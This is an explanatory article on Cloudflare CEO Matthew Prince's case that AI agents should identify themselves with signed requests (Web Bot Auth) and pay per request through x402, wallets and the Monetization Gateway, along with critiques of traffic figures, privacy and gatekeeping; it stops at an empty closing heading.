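# Matthew Prince on how AI agents should identify themselves and pay on the web

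## Why Prince thinks agents must identify themselves and pay

Matthew Prince, the co-founder and chief executive of Cloudflare, argues that AI agents should show who sent them and pay for what they use. Cloudflare's network carries traffic between a large share of the world's websites and the people and programs that visit them. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out online tasks for a person or organisation, such as comparing cameras, booking a hotel or pulling figures from a database. In 2025 Prince made this case mainly about the programs that collect web pages for AI companies, and over the following year he extended it to agents that shop. To support identification and payment, Cloudflare has meanwhile worked on a way for bots to sign their requests, a way to make payments within web requests, and NET Dollar, a digital dollar token it announced in September 2025.

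### Prince and Cloudflare

Prince came to the subject through law and anti-spam work. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Cloudflare Founder and CEO Matthew Prince About Internet History*, from September 2025, he told the analyst Ben Thompson that he had studied English literature, trained as a lawyer, taught law part-time and run a small anti-spam company before attending Harvard Business School. One of that company's side projects tracked how spammers harvest email addresses. Prince, his classmate Michelle Zatlyn and the engineer Lee Holloway turned that project into a plan for "a firewall in the cloud", and Cloudflare launched in 2010.

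When a site signs up with Cloudflare, each request to it first reaches a Cloudflare machine, which can answer from a stored copy, pass the request on to the site's own server, or refuse it. According to *Content Independence Day, one year on*, a mid-2026 post by Cloudflare staff members Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, more than 20% of the web is behind the network, and nearly 80% of leading AI companies are customers. That position makes Prince's proposals practicable, because Cloudflare can offer a new setting to all of those sites without each one writing its own software. It also gives the company a stake in the outcome. When Thompson suggested that whoever ran a market between publishers and AI companies might make a lot of money, Prince answered that Cloudflare would capture some of the value if it added any.

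### Labels, signatures and codes

A crawler is a program that fetches web pages in bulk to build a search index, train an AI model, or supply one with information. An agent also fetches pages, but to complete a particular task for its user. "Bot" covers both, along with malicious programs that probe sites for weaknesses.

Browsers and bots both request pages through HTTP, the web's basic protocol, and each request normally includes a User-Agent header, a short label naming the program that sent it. HTTP doesn't verify this label. A scraper's author can enter the name of Google's crawler or of an ordinary browser, and the site can't tell from the label that it is false. *Building an open Agentic Internet*, a post by Cloudflare engineers Galilee, Papper and Galloni, proposes cryptographic identification as the remedy. This method uses a digital signature, a string of characters that a sender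 computes from a message with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since.

Every HTTP reply has a three-digit response code, such as 200 for success or 404 when the server cannot find the page. Code 402, "Payment Required", dates from the 1990s, but sites rarely used it until recently. Charging a fraction of a cent also requires money that software can send cheaply, and Cloudflare favours stablecoins for this. Stablecoins are digital tokens that an issuer backs with reserves so that each keeps a fixed value, usually one US dollar.

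### The bargain that paid for the web

"The web has never been free," Prince told a conference panel in September 2025, according to Lichtenberg (2025), in *Cloudflare CEO warns of a 'Black Mirror' outcome*. In his account, somebody has always paid for it, and the payment came through human attention. Prince and Zatlyn (2025), in *Cloudflare's 2025 Annual Founders' Letter*, describe the old business model as making something compelling, getting people to find it, and getting value from the traffic through advertisements, subscriptions, sales or vanity. They call advertising the only micropayment system that has worked at scale, and say this is why Cloudflare never built an ad blocker.

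Search engines fitted into that model because they sent readers back to the sites they copied. Prince says Google once sent a site one visitor for every two pages it crawled (Fortune, 2025). He says answer engines, his term for ChatGPT, Claude and the AI summaries at the top of Google's results, are a better product for 95% of users 95% of the time. But they break this exchange, because a reader who already has the answer has no need to click. The person who reviewed a camera loses that reader, even though a shop still makes the sale.

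How far the exchange has broken down is harder to say. Prince told Thompson that a click from Google had become ten times harder to get than a decade earlier, for the same amount of content, and that a click from OpenAI was 750 times harder and one from Anthropic 30,000 times. In March 2026 he spoke on stage at the South by Southwest festival for Masters of Scale's *The internet is breaking. So what's next?*, and by then his multiples were 50, 3,500 and 65,000. The two sets do not fit together well. In March he put the Google multiple of eighteen months before at 20, twice what he had told Thompson in between, and he did not explain the calculation either time. There is better support for the direction than for the size. Lichtenberg reports that Neil Vogel, whose company publishes *People*, put Google's part of its traffic at around 65% in the past and in the high twenties by September 2025.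 (Vogel was working with Cloudflare on blocking crawlers, so he is not a disinterested witness.)

Prince and Zatlyn argue that visits from agents need "different rules of the road" from visits by people, even though an agent acts for a person. Someone whose agent summarises twenty news sources has given none of them a page view, and "Agents don't click on ads." Subscriptions would not work either, they argue, if one agent could gather articles through a single subscriber's account and pass them to many users.

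Prince's own engineers put more emphasis on the case for letting agents in. Galilee and colleagues point out that an agent has a paying human behind it and warn site owners that blocking the agent means blocking a customer. That seems right for a shop or a software company, but it does not help a newspaper, whose product is the text the agent takes. Prince's argument from attention describes the newspaper's problem.

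### Scarcity, and who is asking

Prince told Thompson he saw three ways this could end. Journalists and researchers could go out of business. A handful of AI companies could employ them directly, as the Medici family kept artists in the fifteenth century, so that what people know would depend on which company they subscribed to. Or AI companies could share part of their revenue with those who make the content. Prince wants the third outcome, and he roughly sketched a pool into which each AI company would pay one dollar a year for every monthly user. He estimated that this would total about $10 billion, enough to replace all web advertising revenue outside the big social platforms.

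At a dollar per user, Prince's total requires ten billion monthly users. Weiss and colleagues put the number of people who regularly use generative AI at 2.5 billion in mid-2026, so the total is reachable only if the average person uses four services and counts as a user of each, or if the fee is higher than a dollar.

Nobody will pay into such a pool for pages they can take for free. Prince argues that "all markets require scarcity", so site owners must first be able to withhold their pages. His main example is Reddit, which blocked bots and then, he said, received $120 million from Google and OpenAI in 2024. He said *The New York Times* got a seventh as much for a similar quantity of text, and he inferred that AI companies pay most for what they cannot find elsewhere. The inference may be right, but the comparison is imprecise. He described the two quantities of text as equal "within an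 order of magnitude", so one could be up to ten times the other, which could by itself explain the sevenfold difference in price.

Thompson objected that text is so easy to copy that even if 45% of sites held out, the rest would determine the outcome. Prince conceded "Potentially," but said AI companies would still find it hard to do without the missing material. His other difficulty is Google. He said in March 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic answer requests for payment with "We will as soon as Google does."

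A site that wants to refuse one company's crawler, admit another's and sell access to a third needs a reliable way to tell them apart, not a label that anyone can copy. Prince mostly left this step implicit in 2025. Weiss and colleagues make it explicit, calling verifiable self-identification, together with a declaration of the crawl's purpose, fundamental to a sustainable ecosystem. The declaration of purpose matters as much as the identification. Google's main crawler has long gathered pages for both search and AI, so a publisher could know that a request came from Google and still be unable to admit it for only one of those purposes. Brady (2026), in *Bots now outnumber human traffic on the web*, reports some progress on this: in September 2026 Cloudflare introduced a setting that keeps a site in search while refusing AI training, and Apple, Google and Microsoft agreed to it.

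### From crawlers to every agent

In July 2025 Cloudflare was still focused on crawlers, and it began blocking AI training crawlers by default on new domains. By 25 September it was also discussing agents that book flights and order groceries, which it described in the press release announcing NET Dollar (Cloudflare, 2025). In the same release, Prince predicted a business model of "pay-per-use, fractional payments, and microtransactions". The following month, Cloudflare said it was working with Visa and other payment companies to extend Web Bot Auth, its identity protocol for bots, to shopping agents.

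At South by Southwest, Prince gave a different reason for caring about agents. He said that people use brands as a shortcut to judge quality, but agents have no use for them, and that a shop's being nearby or having a friendly owner doesn't affect an agent's choice. He feared that agents would therefore send their business to the largest sellers, and said he was "terrified for small business". He proposed a record of sales, returns and customer-service response rates that agents could verify cryptographically, so that an unknown shop could show it was reliable. Under this proposal the seller would identify itself to the agent, whereas Prince asks crawlers to identify themselves to websites.

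Retailers had not decided whether they wanted AI agents on their sites. Prince said that Walmart welcomed them, while Amazon was suing the AI company Perplexity to keep its shopping agent out. He took the disagreement between two such capable retailers as a sign of how uncertain everyone was.

His plainest statement on identity came on 4 August 2026, when Cloudflare announced names and wallets for agents. He said a business visited by an agent needs "to know who sent it", and that Cloudflare could "give agents a face", meaning a link to the human or organisation that owns them. Businesses would then learn on whose behalf an agent acts, whereas a publisher negotiating over a crawler needs to know only which company runs it. Cloudflare's stated reason is fraud rather than lost advertising, because a seller cannot tell a real customer's assistant from someone abusing free trials. Identification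 also affects the customer's privacy, and Roberts (2026), in *Cloudflare just launched a permanent ID tool and wallet for AI shopping*, notes that users can choose to stay pseudonymous.

Prince's colleagues make the broadest version of this argument. Stephanie Cohen, Cloudflare's chief strategy officer, told Roberts that the company was building towards a future in which "every interaction on the internet is a chance for commerce". She argued that people's dislike of making many small purchases doesn't apply to bots, so sellers can offer information piece by piece for pennies instead of bundling it into subscriptions. Galilee and colleagues imagine a recipe site that charges a fraction of a cent per fetch and a non-profit data provider that bills anyone, human or bot, who exceeds its limits, but they name no site that supports itself this way.

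Prince's own account in September 2026 focused more on publishing. Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare CEO expects bot traffic to hit 1,000 times human*, summarises his interview on The Verge's podcast *Decoder*, where he spoke of crawlers paying "a thousandth of a penny" or a fraction of a penny per access. Subscriptions to AI assistants would fund these payments, much as Spotify subscriptions fund musicians.

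### What the traffic figures measure

Much of the urgency in Prince's argument comes from his claim that bots now generate more web traffic than people. He told TBPN, a technology talk show, in June 2026 that bots had made up about 20% of traffic for most of Cloudflare's history. At the end of 2025 he expected them to pass humans by the end of 2027, and in March 2026 he moved the date to the first half of 2027. His staff then told him that bots had already passed humans in May 2026. On 3 June he published figures from Cloudflare Radar, the company's public traffic data, showing that bots made 57.4% of HTTP requests for web content and people made 42.6%.

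These figures measure shares of requests, not visitors or purchases. If a person views five pages and an agent views 5,000 before each buys one camera, the agent accounts for a thousand times as many requests. Galilee and colleagues also found that well-behaved bots made billions of useless requests for pages that had not changed since the bots' last visit. The data come from Cloudflare's own network, and Prince himself called them rough, according to *Cloudflare CEO says the web's future is "pay to crawl"* in The Decoder, a news site unconnected with the podcast.

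The 57.4% figure also covers all bots, not just agents. On TBPN Prince said that the count runs "across the board" and includes Google's crawler, and in his June post he wrote that bot, crawler and agent all mean the same thing. Weiss and colleagues write that "agent traffic" crossed a historic threshold, but they cite the share of all non-human traffic. In their breakdown of requests from crawlers whose purpose Cloudflare can identify, 52% were for AI training in June 2026, up from 22% in spring 2025. Crawlers that mix search, agent use and training made over 36%, and pure search crawling had a small and shrinking share. The best published breakdown therefore shows a surge in training. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) calls agents the fastest-growing part of automated traffic, though they could still be a small share of it. The distinction matters little for publishers,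 since training crawlers do not look at advertisements either. It matters more for the argument about shopping, which depends on large numbers of agents.

Prince has also made a bolder, longer-term forecast, telling TBPN he would not be surprised if, in five years or so, "bot traffic will be a thousand times human traffic online". TechSpot's *Cloudflare says humans could become a "rounding error"* (2026) reported that Thomas Seifert, the finance chief, made a similar forecast to investors in August, which is where the phrase "rounding error" for the human share comes from. In June there were about 1.35 bot requests for each human one. To reach 1,000 in five years, that ratio would have to grow almost fourfold every year. It grew a little over fivefold as the bots' share rose from 20% to 57.4%, which took several years, though Prince says the rise sped up sharply in early 2026. At the required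 pace, the bots' share would have reached about 63% by August, when Cohen was still giving around 57%, though she may have been repeating the June figure. Prince cautioned on *Decoder*, "I've gone wrong so far in every prediction that I've made on this." So far, he has erred by expecting bot traffic to grow more slowly than it did.

The forecast assumes that an agent will check 5,000 sites where a person would check five, and charging for access would affect whether it does. Reading 5,000 pages would cost five cents at a thousandth of a penny each but $50 at a penny each, and few people would let an agent spend $50 on choosing a camera.

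## How a signed agent proves who operates it

Web Bot Auth is Cloudflare's replacement for the User-Agent label, which any scraper can copy. A bot's operator signs the bot's requests and publishes the public key on its own domain, where any site can fetch it. Cloudflare published the proposal in May 2025. Thibault Meunier, one of its engineers, now writes the specification with Sandor Major of Google, and Cloudflare has built its "signed agents" class on it.

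### One request, step by step

Suppose a company runs a travel-booking agent from the domain assistant.example, and a user asks the agent for a room at hotel.example. Before the agent sends anything, the company generates a pair of keys. Cloudflare's *Web Bot Auth*, a guide for bot operators, requires Ed25519, a common signature scheme with short keys. The company keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a file called a key directory, at a fixed path on its domain (/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory). It must serve the file over HTTPS so that whoever fetches it knows it came from that domain.

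The agent then adds three headers to its request. In this example the long strings are shortened and the middle header runs over three lines:

```
GET /rooms HTTP/1.1
Host: hotel.example
Signature-Agent: sig="https://assistant.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig");
                 created=1790000000;expires=1790000060;
                 keyid="k7Qd...x4M";tag="web-bot-auth"
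Signature: sig=:Rt5b...9wA==:
```

| Part | What it holds | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Signature-Agent | The address where the operator publishes its keys | Swapping in another company's address, since the signature covers this one |
| @authority | The domain the agent is visiting | Hotel.example passing the request to another site as if the agent had gone there |
| created, expires | The period of validity, here 60 seconds | Reuse of a copied request next week |
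| keyid | A fingerprint computed from the public key | Confusion between an operator's old and new keys |
| tag | The purpose of the signature | Passing off a signature made for some other purpose |
| Signature | The signature itself | Forgery by anyone without the private key |

When the request arrives, hotel.example (or the Cloudflare machine in front of it) fetches the directory at the Signature-Agent address, keeps a copy for later requests, and picks out the key that matches the keyid. It rebuilds the signed text from the request, tests the signature with the public key, and checks the expiry time and the tag. After these checks, the site applies its own rule, which might be to admit the agent, slow it down or refuse it. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) advises sites to distinguish a signature that fails from one they cannot check, because an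 operator's directory may be offline.

The site must also record which address each key came from. Otherwise an impostor could publish a key at its own domain, wait for the site to store it, and then sign a request that names OpenAI's address. A site that looked up only the key would find it, confirm the signature and credit the request to OpenAI without ever opening OpenAI's directory.

A minimal signature like the one above ties the request to hotel.example but not to any particular page or action there. Anyone who sees it can reuse it on that site until it expires. The agent can limit this reuse by also signing the path and method. The details of an order usually travel in the request body, which the signature covers only if the agent also sends and signs a digest of it. According to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, Cloudflare does not check whether it has seen a signature before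 and instead recommends an expiry of about a minute.

The protocol has no way to revoke a stolen key. The operator can only delete the key from its directory, and each site stops accepting it when the site's saved copy expires. In Meunier and Major's example directory, that takes up to 24 hours.

Cloudflare's software has lagged behind the specification. The current draft requires the labelled form of Signature-Agent in the example, with "sig=" before the address. In June 2026, Cloudflare's guide specified the bare address in quotation marks and said the labelled form would fail Cloudflare's check.

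### Verified bots and signed agents

Cloudflare already kept a list of verified bots, whose operators are open about who they are and what their bots do, and pass its vetting. Lee, in *The age of agents*, the August 2025 post that launched signed agents, explains why agents needed a class of their own. OpenAI's crawler GPTBot works for OpenAI alone. An agent that someone has told to find the best round trip to New York works for that person, and the next user of the same agent may want something quite different. An agent qualifies as a signed agent on three conditions:

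- An end user generally directs it, rather than a single company.
- The infrastructure or remote browser it runs on signs its requests through Web Bot Auth, and Cloudflare validates the signatures.
- It complies with Cloudflare's signed agent policy.

Signed agents must identify themselves with signatures. Verified bots may instead use older methods, such as a reverse DNS lookup, which checks the domain name registered for the sender's network address. The first four signed agents were ChatGPT agent, Block's Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser.

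Cloudflare classifies traffic by who directs it, even when the software is the same. Its Browser Rendering service, which lets customers control a browser remotely, is a signed agent. Cloudflare's URL Scanner runs on Browser Rendering but is a verified bot, because Cloudflare itself directs it and gives it a separate signature. Being in either class does not make an agent pass as a person. Cloudflare's bot-management system always gives Browser Rendering a score of 1, the score for traffic that is certainly automated.

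### Finding the keys, and who uses them

A site can easily look up the keys of a few famous crawlers, but not those of a million small agents. To deal with this, Cloudflare, together with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore (Amazon's platform for building and running agents), proposed a registry format on 30 October 2025. A registry is a plain text list of the addresses of key directories. Anyone can maintain one and, according to the marketing news site PPC Land, host it on GitHub or even send it as an email attachment. A site can import several, perhaps one for academic crawlers and another for search engines.

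Cloudflare paired the registry with a "signature-agent card", on which an operator gives its name, contact details, purpose and expected rate of requests. Operators fill in their own cards, so a signature can confirm which domain a card belongs to but cannot confirm that its contents are true. The IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) was still an individual proposal in June 2026, which means that no IETF working group had taken it on. (The IETF, or Internet Engineering Task Force, writes most of the internet's technical standards.)

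Adoption of the signatures themselves has gone further. Rijo lists OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, Shopify, Vercel and the login company Stytch among those that sign requests or support signing. Visa's and Mastercard's schemes for recognising shopping agents use the same protocol. Google calls its implementation experimental, signs only some requests from its Google-Agent, and advises sites to keep using address checks by default. When Amazon's browser service joined, it signed with one key for the whole platform, so a site could recognise Amazon's platform but not the business using it. Separate keys for each customer were still to come.

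Web Bot Auth is not yet a standard, though companies have been using it since before the IETF's working group on it had any documents. The IETF chartered the group in October 2025, and the group adopted its first document, Meunier and Major's draft, about ten months later, on 1 September 2026. The draft is now the group's working text, which it can still change, and this version expires in March 2027 unless the group replaces it.

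### What a signature does not prove

A valid signature proves that someone with a key from assistant.example's directory signed this request. Meunier and Major write that it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether the request is authorised. The site learns a domain, which is only as useful as what the site knows about the domain's owner. A site knows a lot about the owner of chatgpt.com but almost nothing about the owner of a domain registered last week, and that owner can abandon the domain and use another. The protocol is for honest operators who want sites to recognise them. To decide whether to trust an operator, a site needs information from elsewhere, often from Cloudflare's vetting.

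Knowing who operates an agent does not show whether it will behave well. Bailey and Vartanian (2026), in *Breaking the Open Web Won’t Stop the Bad Bots*, give the example of a company that truthfully names itself and then requests pages from a site 10,000 times a minute. Cloudflare made a similar point in April 2026, writing that "there are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans" and that site owners need to know a visitor's intent and behaviour. A signature helps indirectly, because a site can record how each signer behaves and use that record when the signer returns.

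Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, points out that knowing which software is making a request reveals little about whether the request should be granted. An agent may also prove that it has authority to do something without revealing who gave it that authority. Meunier and Major leave delegation out of their protocol. In one of their examples, a user named Alice has an agent that works through a remote browser, and both the agent and the browser sign the request. Together, the signatures show that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not that the agent authorised the browser to act for it, let alone that Alice approved a purchase.

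A signature also doesn't show that an AI model is involved. Meunier and Major's definition of an agent includes curl, a command-line program for fetching pages, so a script that checks one price every hour can sign the same way ChatGPT does.

Most requests carry no signature. Meunier and Major warn sites not to infer anything from a missing signature, since the sender may be a person, an ordinary script or an agent whose operator has not adopted the protocol. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and established businesses, Loosemore (2026) adds that some agents work inside the customer's own browser or app, where a service may be unable to tell them from the customer. He recommends safeguards on the action itself, such as a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the customer before anything serious, a receipt and a way to undo the result. These work whether or not the agent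 has identified itself, so they protect a bank or a shop better than signatures alone.

### The user behind a shared agent

When thousands of people use one signed agent, a site can recognise the agent but not the individual people. If one of them abuses free trials, the site can either block the agent and lose the agent's other users, or put up with the abuse. Bryan Becker discusses this problem in Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026), published on 5 November. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports that Becker lists 14 difficulties that agents create for sites, including disputed orders and articles that agents read without anyone seeing an advertisement. Becker's principle is that a site and its user should have the same relationship and responsibilities whether or not the user acts through an agent. He confines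 the main argument to agents that run on somebody else's computers, such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots, and treats agents on the user's own machine separately.

Cloudflare's immediate remedy is a Hashed User ID, which lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent without affecting the others. A hash is a string that a program computes from an input, such as an account number. The same input always gives the same string, but the string does not directly reveal the input. A site can therefore recognise a returning troublesome account without learning the person's name.

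That same consistency reduces privacy, because a site that can recognise an abuser can also recognise everyone else and build up a history of what each of them sent an agent to do. If several sites received the same string for one person, they could combine their histories. Giving each site a different string would prevent a direct match, but each site would still have its own history. Flanagan worries about this kind of linking because an agent's instructions can be more revealing than browsing. Visits to several airline sites show that someone may be travelling, while a request to an agent for a flight could also reveal a medical condition, a price limit and a job interview the person is hiding from their employer.

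Anonymous credentials would protect users better. An issuer gives the user a cryptographic token, and the user's agent can later prove that it holds a valid token and has not exceeded some limit, without revealing which one. Two visits by the same person then look unrelated. Cloudflare mentioned the technique in October 2025 as a way to limit the rate of agents' requests without tracking people. But a site that cannot connect two visits also cannot recognise a loyal customer or trace a disputed order to an account. An anonymous credential would be enough for a newspaper that only wants to cap how much each reader's agent takes. A shop that delivers goods will usually need to know its customer anyway, so a persistent identifier adds less to what the shop already knows.

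Meunier and Major leave user authentication and anonymous authentication out of scope for Web Bot Auth, and they advise against tying a key to an individual because sites could use the key to track that person. Giving agents "a face," as Prince promises, therefore requires another layer on top of the signature. Cloudflare has announced a coalition, Trusted Agent Delegation, to take proposals for such a layer to standards bodies, but it has not named the members.

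### Cloudflare as gatekeeper

Balázs Nemethi, a contributor to the Agent Community website, called signatures "the right primitive" but objected to how Cloudflare was using them. *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* (Nemethi, 2025) argues that the valuable part is the label, which Cloudflare controls. To get it, an operator has to apply, meet Cloudflare's policy and send enough traffic, and Cloudflare removes inactive agents from the list. This puts new or specialised agents at a disadvantage, since they need access to build up traffic and traffic to get the label.

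The result could be a two-tier web where sites admit agents from large companies but block a student's home-made agent. In slides for a July 2025 IETF meeting, a presenter discussing reCAPTCHA, Google's bot-detection service, wrote that agents are "guilty by association" with abusive automation and "will need special treatment" to succeed. If that treatment depends on a list, whoever keeps the list has a good deal of power over which agents succeed.

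The dispute resumed in August 2026, when Cloudflare announced its wallets and let people claim names for their agents. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* collects reactions from the forum Hacker News. One commenter argued that websites had never agreed on a single provider of identity for agents, and that Cloudflare had seen how much power the role would bring. Another found that somebody had already claimed his company's name and several variants, and asked what purpose this could serve, without domain validation, other than fraud or impersonation. Web Bot Auth avoids this problem because an operator can sign only for a domain where it can publish keys. The complaint is still a fair criticism of how Cloudflare handles agent names, because the company already had a working way to tie identity to domains and did not require it here.

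The protocol is open, which is a good answer to the charge that Cloudflare owns the technology. Google co-writes the draft, anyone can publish a registry, and developers have written verification modules for the Apache and Caddy web servers, so a site can check signatures without Cloudflare. Openness is a weaker answer to the concern that Cloudflare controls which agents it labels as verified. Meunier and Major designed the protocol so that a bot and a site need no prior relationship, yet Cloudflare's guide tells operators to register their key directory and wait for approval before their requests count as verified. More than a fifth of the web is behind Cloudflare, so an agent that every other registry accepts would still have good reason to apply for Cloudflare's approval.

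Identification is also optional. Meunier and Major write that a client may choose whether to sign, and *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access* (Manic, 2026) describes the agent identity announced in August as optional. But if most sites turned unsigned agents away, operators would have to sign even though the specification doesn't require it.

Legislation could narrow the choice further. Bailey and Vartanian describe a federal bill, the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, that would allow penalties of up to $53,000 for using a bot that hides its identity or purpose and is reasonably likely to burden a website. A New York bill would let news publishers subpoena the identity behind a crawler without showing any harm. Neither bill had become law when they wrote in October 2026. Operators could meet both bills' disclosure requirements without Web Bot Auth, but in many cases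 they could no longer stay anonymous. Bailey, Vartanian and others object that journalists and researchers sometimes need anonymity, for example to study how a company's site behaves when the company does not know who is watching.

The remaining reply is that site owners decide which agents to admit, whatever Cloudflare's list contains. Cloudflare introduced controls for this in November (*See the agents, set the terms*, 2026). Owners can see which personal agents visit, and can block some of them only on pages with advertisements. A retailer with its own security team can use such settings to admit an agent that Cloudflare has never vetted, or refuse one that it has. A small site is more likely to keep the defaults, which Cloudflare chooses, as it did for training crawlers in 2025.

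## How an agent would pay within a web request

A site that can recognise an agent can charge it, as well as admit or refuse it. Cloudflare has worked towards this since July 2025, first with a way to charge crawlers, then with an open payment protocol, a gateway for charging any caller and a wallet for agents. A small group of sellers now uses the gateway. In August 2026, wallet users could reserve a name but could not yet add money.

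### From crawlers to any caller

Before July 2025, a publisher that wanted money from an AI company had to know the right person there and negotiate a deal, which few small sites could do. Cloudflare then introduced pay per crawl in a private beta. A site could allow, block or charge each crawler, and a crawler that had to pay received the 402 code.

An AI company that pays a publisher per fetch can pay for an article once and use it in a million answers. Cloudflare has since added Pay Per Use, which pays publishers for those uses, according to *Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta* (Southern, 2026). The buyers report the uses, so a publisher's income depends on how honestly they count.

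In September 2025 Cloudflare and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase announced a foundation for x402, a protocol Coinbase had started for making payments within web requests. Prince wanted the foundation to be neutral because he expected x402 to become a core protocol for agents' purchases, and "the Internet's core protocols have always been driven by independent governance" (Cloudflare's press release). In April 2026 Coinbase handed the protocol to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after open-source projects. The Linux Foundation reported that forty organisations had joined the x402 Foundation by the time it began operating. Seventeen of them, including American Express, Amazon Web Services, Cloudflare and Coinbase, held seats on its governing board, according to Solana Compass' *Linux Foundation Launches x402 Foundation as Open Standards Body*. PayPal gained a seat in November.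 The board handles budgets, marketing and business oversight (EconoTimes, *PayPal Gains a Governing Board Seat at x402 Foundation* (2026)), and it needs the Linux Foundation's approval to change its own charter.

A few companies run most of the x402 system, though no single company controls the x402 Foundation. InfoQ's *Cloudflare and AWS Embed x402 Agent Payments at the Edge* reports that the payment tools Cloudflare and AWS released in mid-2026 both relied on Coinbase's service to verify payments.

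The Monetization Gateway lets sellers charge any caller, not just crawlers, and charge for datasets, APIs (interfaces through which programs request data or services) and tools for AI models as well as pages. Cloudflare opened a waitlist for it on 1 July 2026. In *Announcing the Monetization Gateway*, Lohe, Ridgely and Papper describe rules that Cloudflare plans to let sellers write. A seller could charge one cent for every request to a premium section, or up to $2 for generating an image, depending on the computing it takes. A seller could also charge only callers who have no account, so that existing customers carry on as before.

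Cloudflare then began a closed beta for buyers and sellers in the United States on 30 September. Rohin Lohe, the product manager, told Fortune that Cloudflare planned to make the Gateway widely available by early 2027 (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Cloudflare just announced a tool that lets businesses charge AI agents*). Cloudflare's *Monetization Gateway beta* (2026) lists three of the first sellers: Ceramic.ai, the investors' social network Stocktwits, and Cloudflare's own AI Gateway. None of the three is a news publisher, the kind of business Prince began his argument with.

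### One paid request, step by step

Suppose the travel agent from assistant.example wants to know how often a certain flight runs late before it books. The site delays.example sells that record for one cent a request. Under x402 the purchase goes like this:

1. The agent requests the record in the ordinary way.
2. The server, or the Cloudflare machine in front of it, replies with code 402. A header called PAYMENT-REQUIRED gives the price, the accepted currency and the address to pay.
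3. The agent's wallet signs an authorisation to transfer one cent to that address. No money has moved yet, so the authorisation resembles a signed cheque.
4. The agent repeats its request and attaches the authorisation in a PAYMENT-SIGNATURE header.
5. A facilitator, a service that handles the blockchain for the seller, checks the authorisation and submits the transfer. (A blockchain is a shared public ledger. Most x402 payments use Base, which Coinbase started.)
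6. The server sends the record, with a receipt in a PAYMENT-RESPONSE header.

The agent never opens an account or types a card number. Lohe and colleagues describe the payment itself as the credential, so an agent can pay without saying who sent it. Prince's two demands, identification and payment, are therefore separate in practice, and a seller that wants both must also ask for a Web Bot Auth signature.

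The transfer in step 5 incurs a network fee. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) counted 136.7 million x402 payments on Base and estimated their total network fees at about $355,583, or roughly a quarter of a cent per payment. A second estimate, from a larger sample, is about a tenth of a cent. Facilitators have generally paid these fees for their users. Fees of this size are tolerable on a one-cent purchase but unworkable at the "thousandth of a penny" that Prince has suggested for crawlers, where the fee would be at least a hundred times the price of the page.

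Cloudflare's answer, proposed in *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support for x402 transactions*, is to defer payment. The buyer and the server still exchange an offer and a signed commitment at each request, but the buyer pays later, in a batch or under a subscription or licence the two have already agreed. A crawler that read a million pages at a thousandth of a penny each would owe $10. Settling each page separately would cost about $2,600 in network fees at the higher estimate, while one combined payment would cost a fraction of a cent. Cloudflare said it would add the scheme to pay per crawl. Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, also offers batching, for payments as small as a ten-thousandth of a cent.

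A seller that delivers first and collects later is giving the buyer credit, so it has to know who owes the money and whether they are likely to pay. Anonymity is therefore hardest to keep with deferred payments, which are also the cheapest.

### An agent with ten dollars

Cloudflare announced its wallets on 4 August 2026. Papper describes the two planned types in *Announcing Cloudflare Wallets*. A person or company holds an Account Wallet and can add or withdraw money. The owner then gives each agent a Virtual Wallet with its own limits. The agent operates this wallet with an API key (a secret string that identifies a program). For example, a company could give every employee $100 a week for AI services, and anyone who ran out could ask an administrator for more.

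Say the travel agent's owner gives it an allowance of $10, a list of approved sellers that includes delays.example, and a maximum payment of five cents. At one cent a request, the agent can make 1,000 purchases.

| Limit | What it stops | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Allowance of $10 | Any loss above $10 | Waste of the whole $10 |
| Approved sellers | Payments to an unknown or fraudulent site | Useless purchases from an approved site |
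| Maximum payment of $0.05 | A $2 charge for one request | A thousand charges of one cent |

If a bug made the agent request the same flight's record ten times a second, the wallet would approve every payment, because the seller is on the list and each payment is well under the maximum. The $10 would be gone in 100 seconds. Papper says a person will be able to review unexpectedly fast spending, which might catch this case if the person were alerted quickly enough. The same bug at one request a minute would take almost 17 hours to spend the money and would look like normal use.

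InfoQ made this criticism in August, writing that the controls limit individual payments and leave sequences of payments to the application above. That is a little harsh, since the allowance does cap the total. But wallet limits can't detect whether the 400th purchase added anything to the first 399. The agent's developer has to write that check, for instance by having the agent save each record it buys and search those records before buying another.

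The list of approved sellers also works against the wallet's main attraction. Papper wants agents to try dozens or hundreds of services and pick the best, but with the list they can pay only sellers their owner already knows. Without the list, the owner relies on the allowance, which is reasonable for one agent with $10 but less so for a company running 500 agents with $10 each.

The buyer also cannot easily get money back. Lohe and colleagues list "zero chargebacks" among the advantages of stablecoins. That is an advantage for sellers, but it means the agent's owner loses the cent if the agent pays for an empty page. Few people would complain about losing a cent, though a dishonest seller could collect a great many of them.

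Each Cloudflare account can also have a name at cloudflare.pay, and its agents can have names under that one, such as research.example.cloudflare.pay. The name stands in for a cryptographic key that nobody could remember, and Papper compares this to a domain name standing in for a numerical network address. Showing the name is optional, but a seller worried about abuse of free trials may favour agents that show theirs.

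When Cloudflare opened the service, users could only reserve names. Cloudflare (2026) tells users in a guide updated on 19 August that a reserved name does not yet let them send, receive or hold funds, and does not guarantee them a wallet later. Grigera Naón wrote on 30 September that agents could spend from a linked wallet, but this probably describes the planned product. Buyers in the Gateway's beta presumably pay from other companies' wallets, since any wallet that supports x402 should work.

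### The trouble with micropayments

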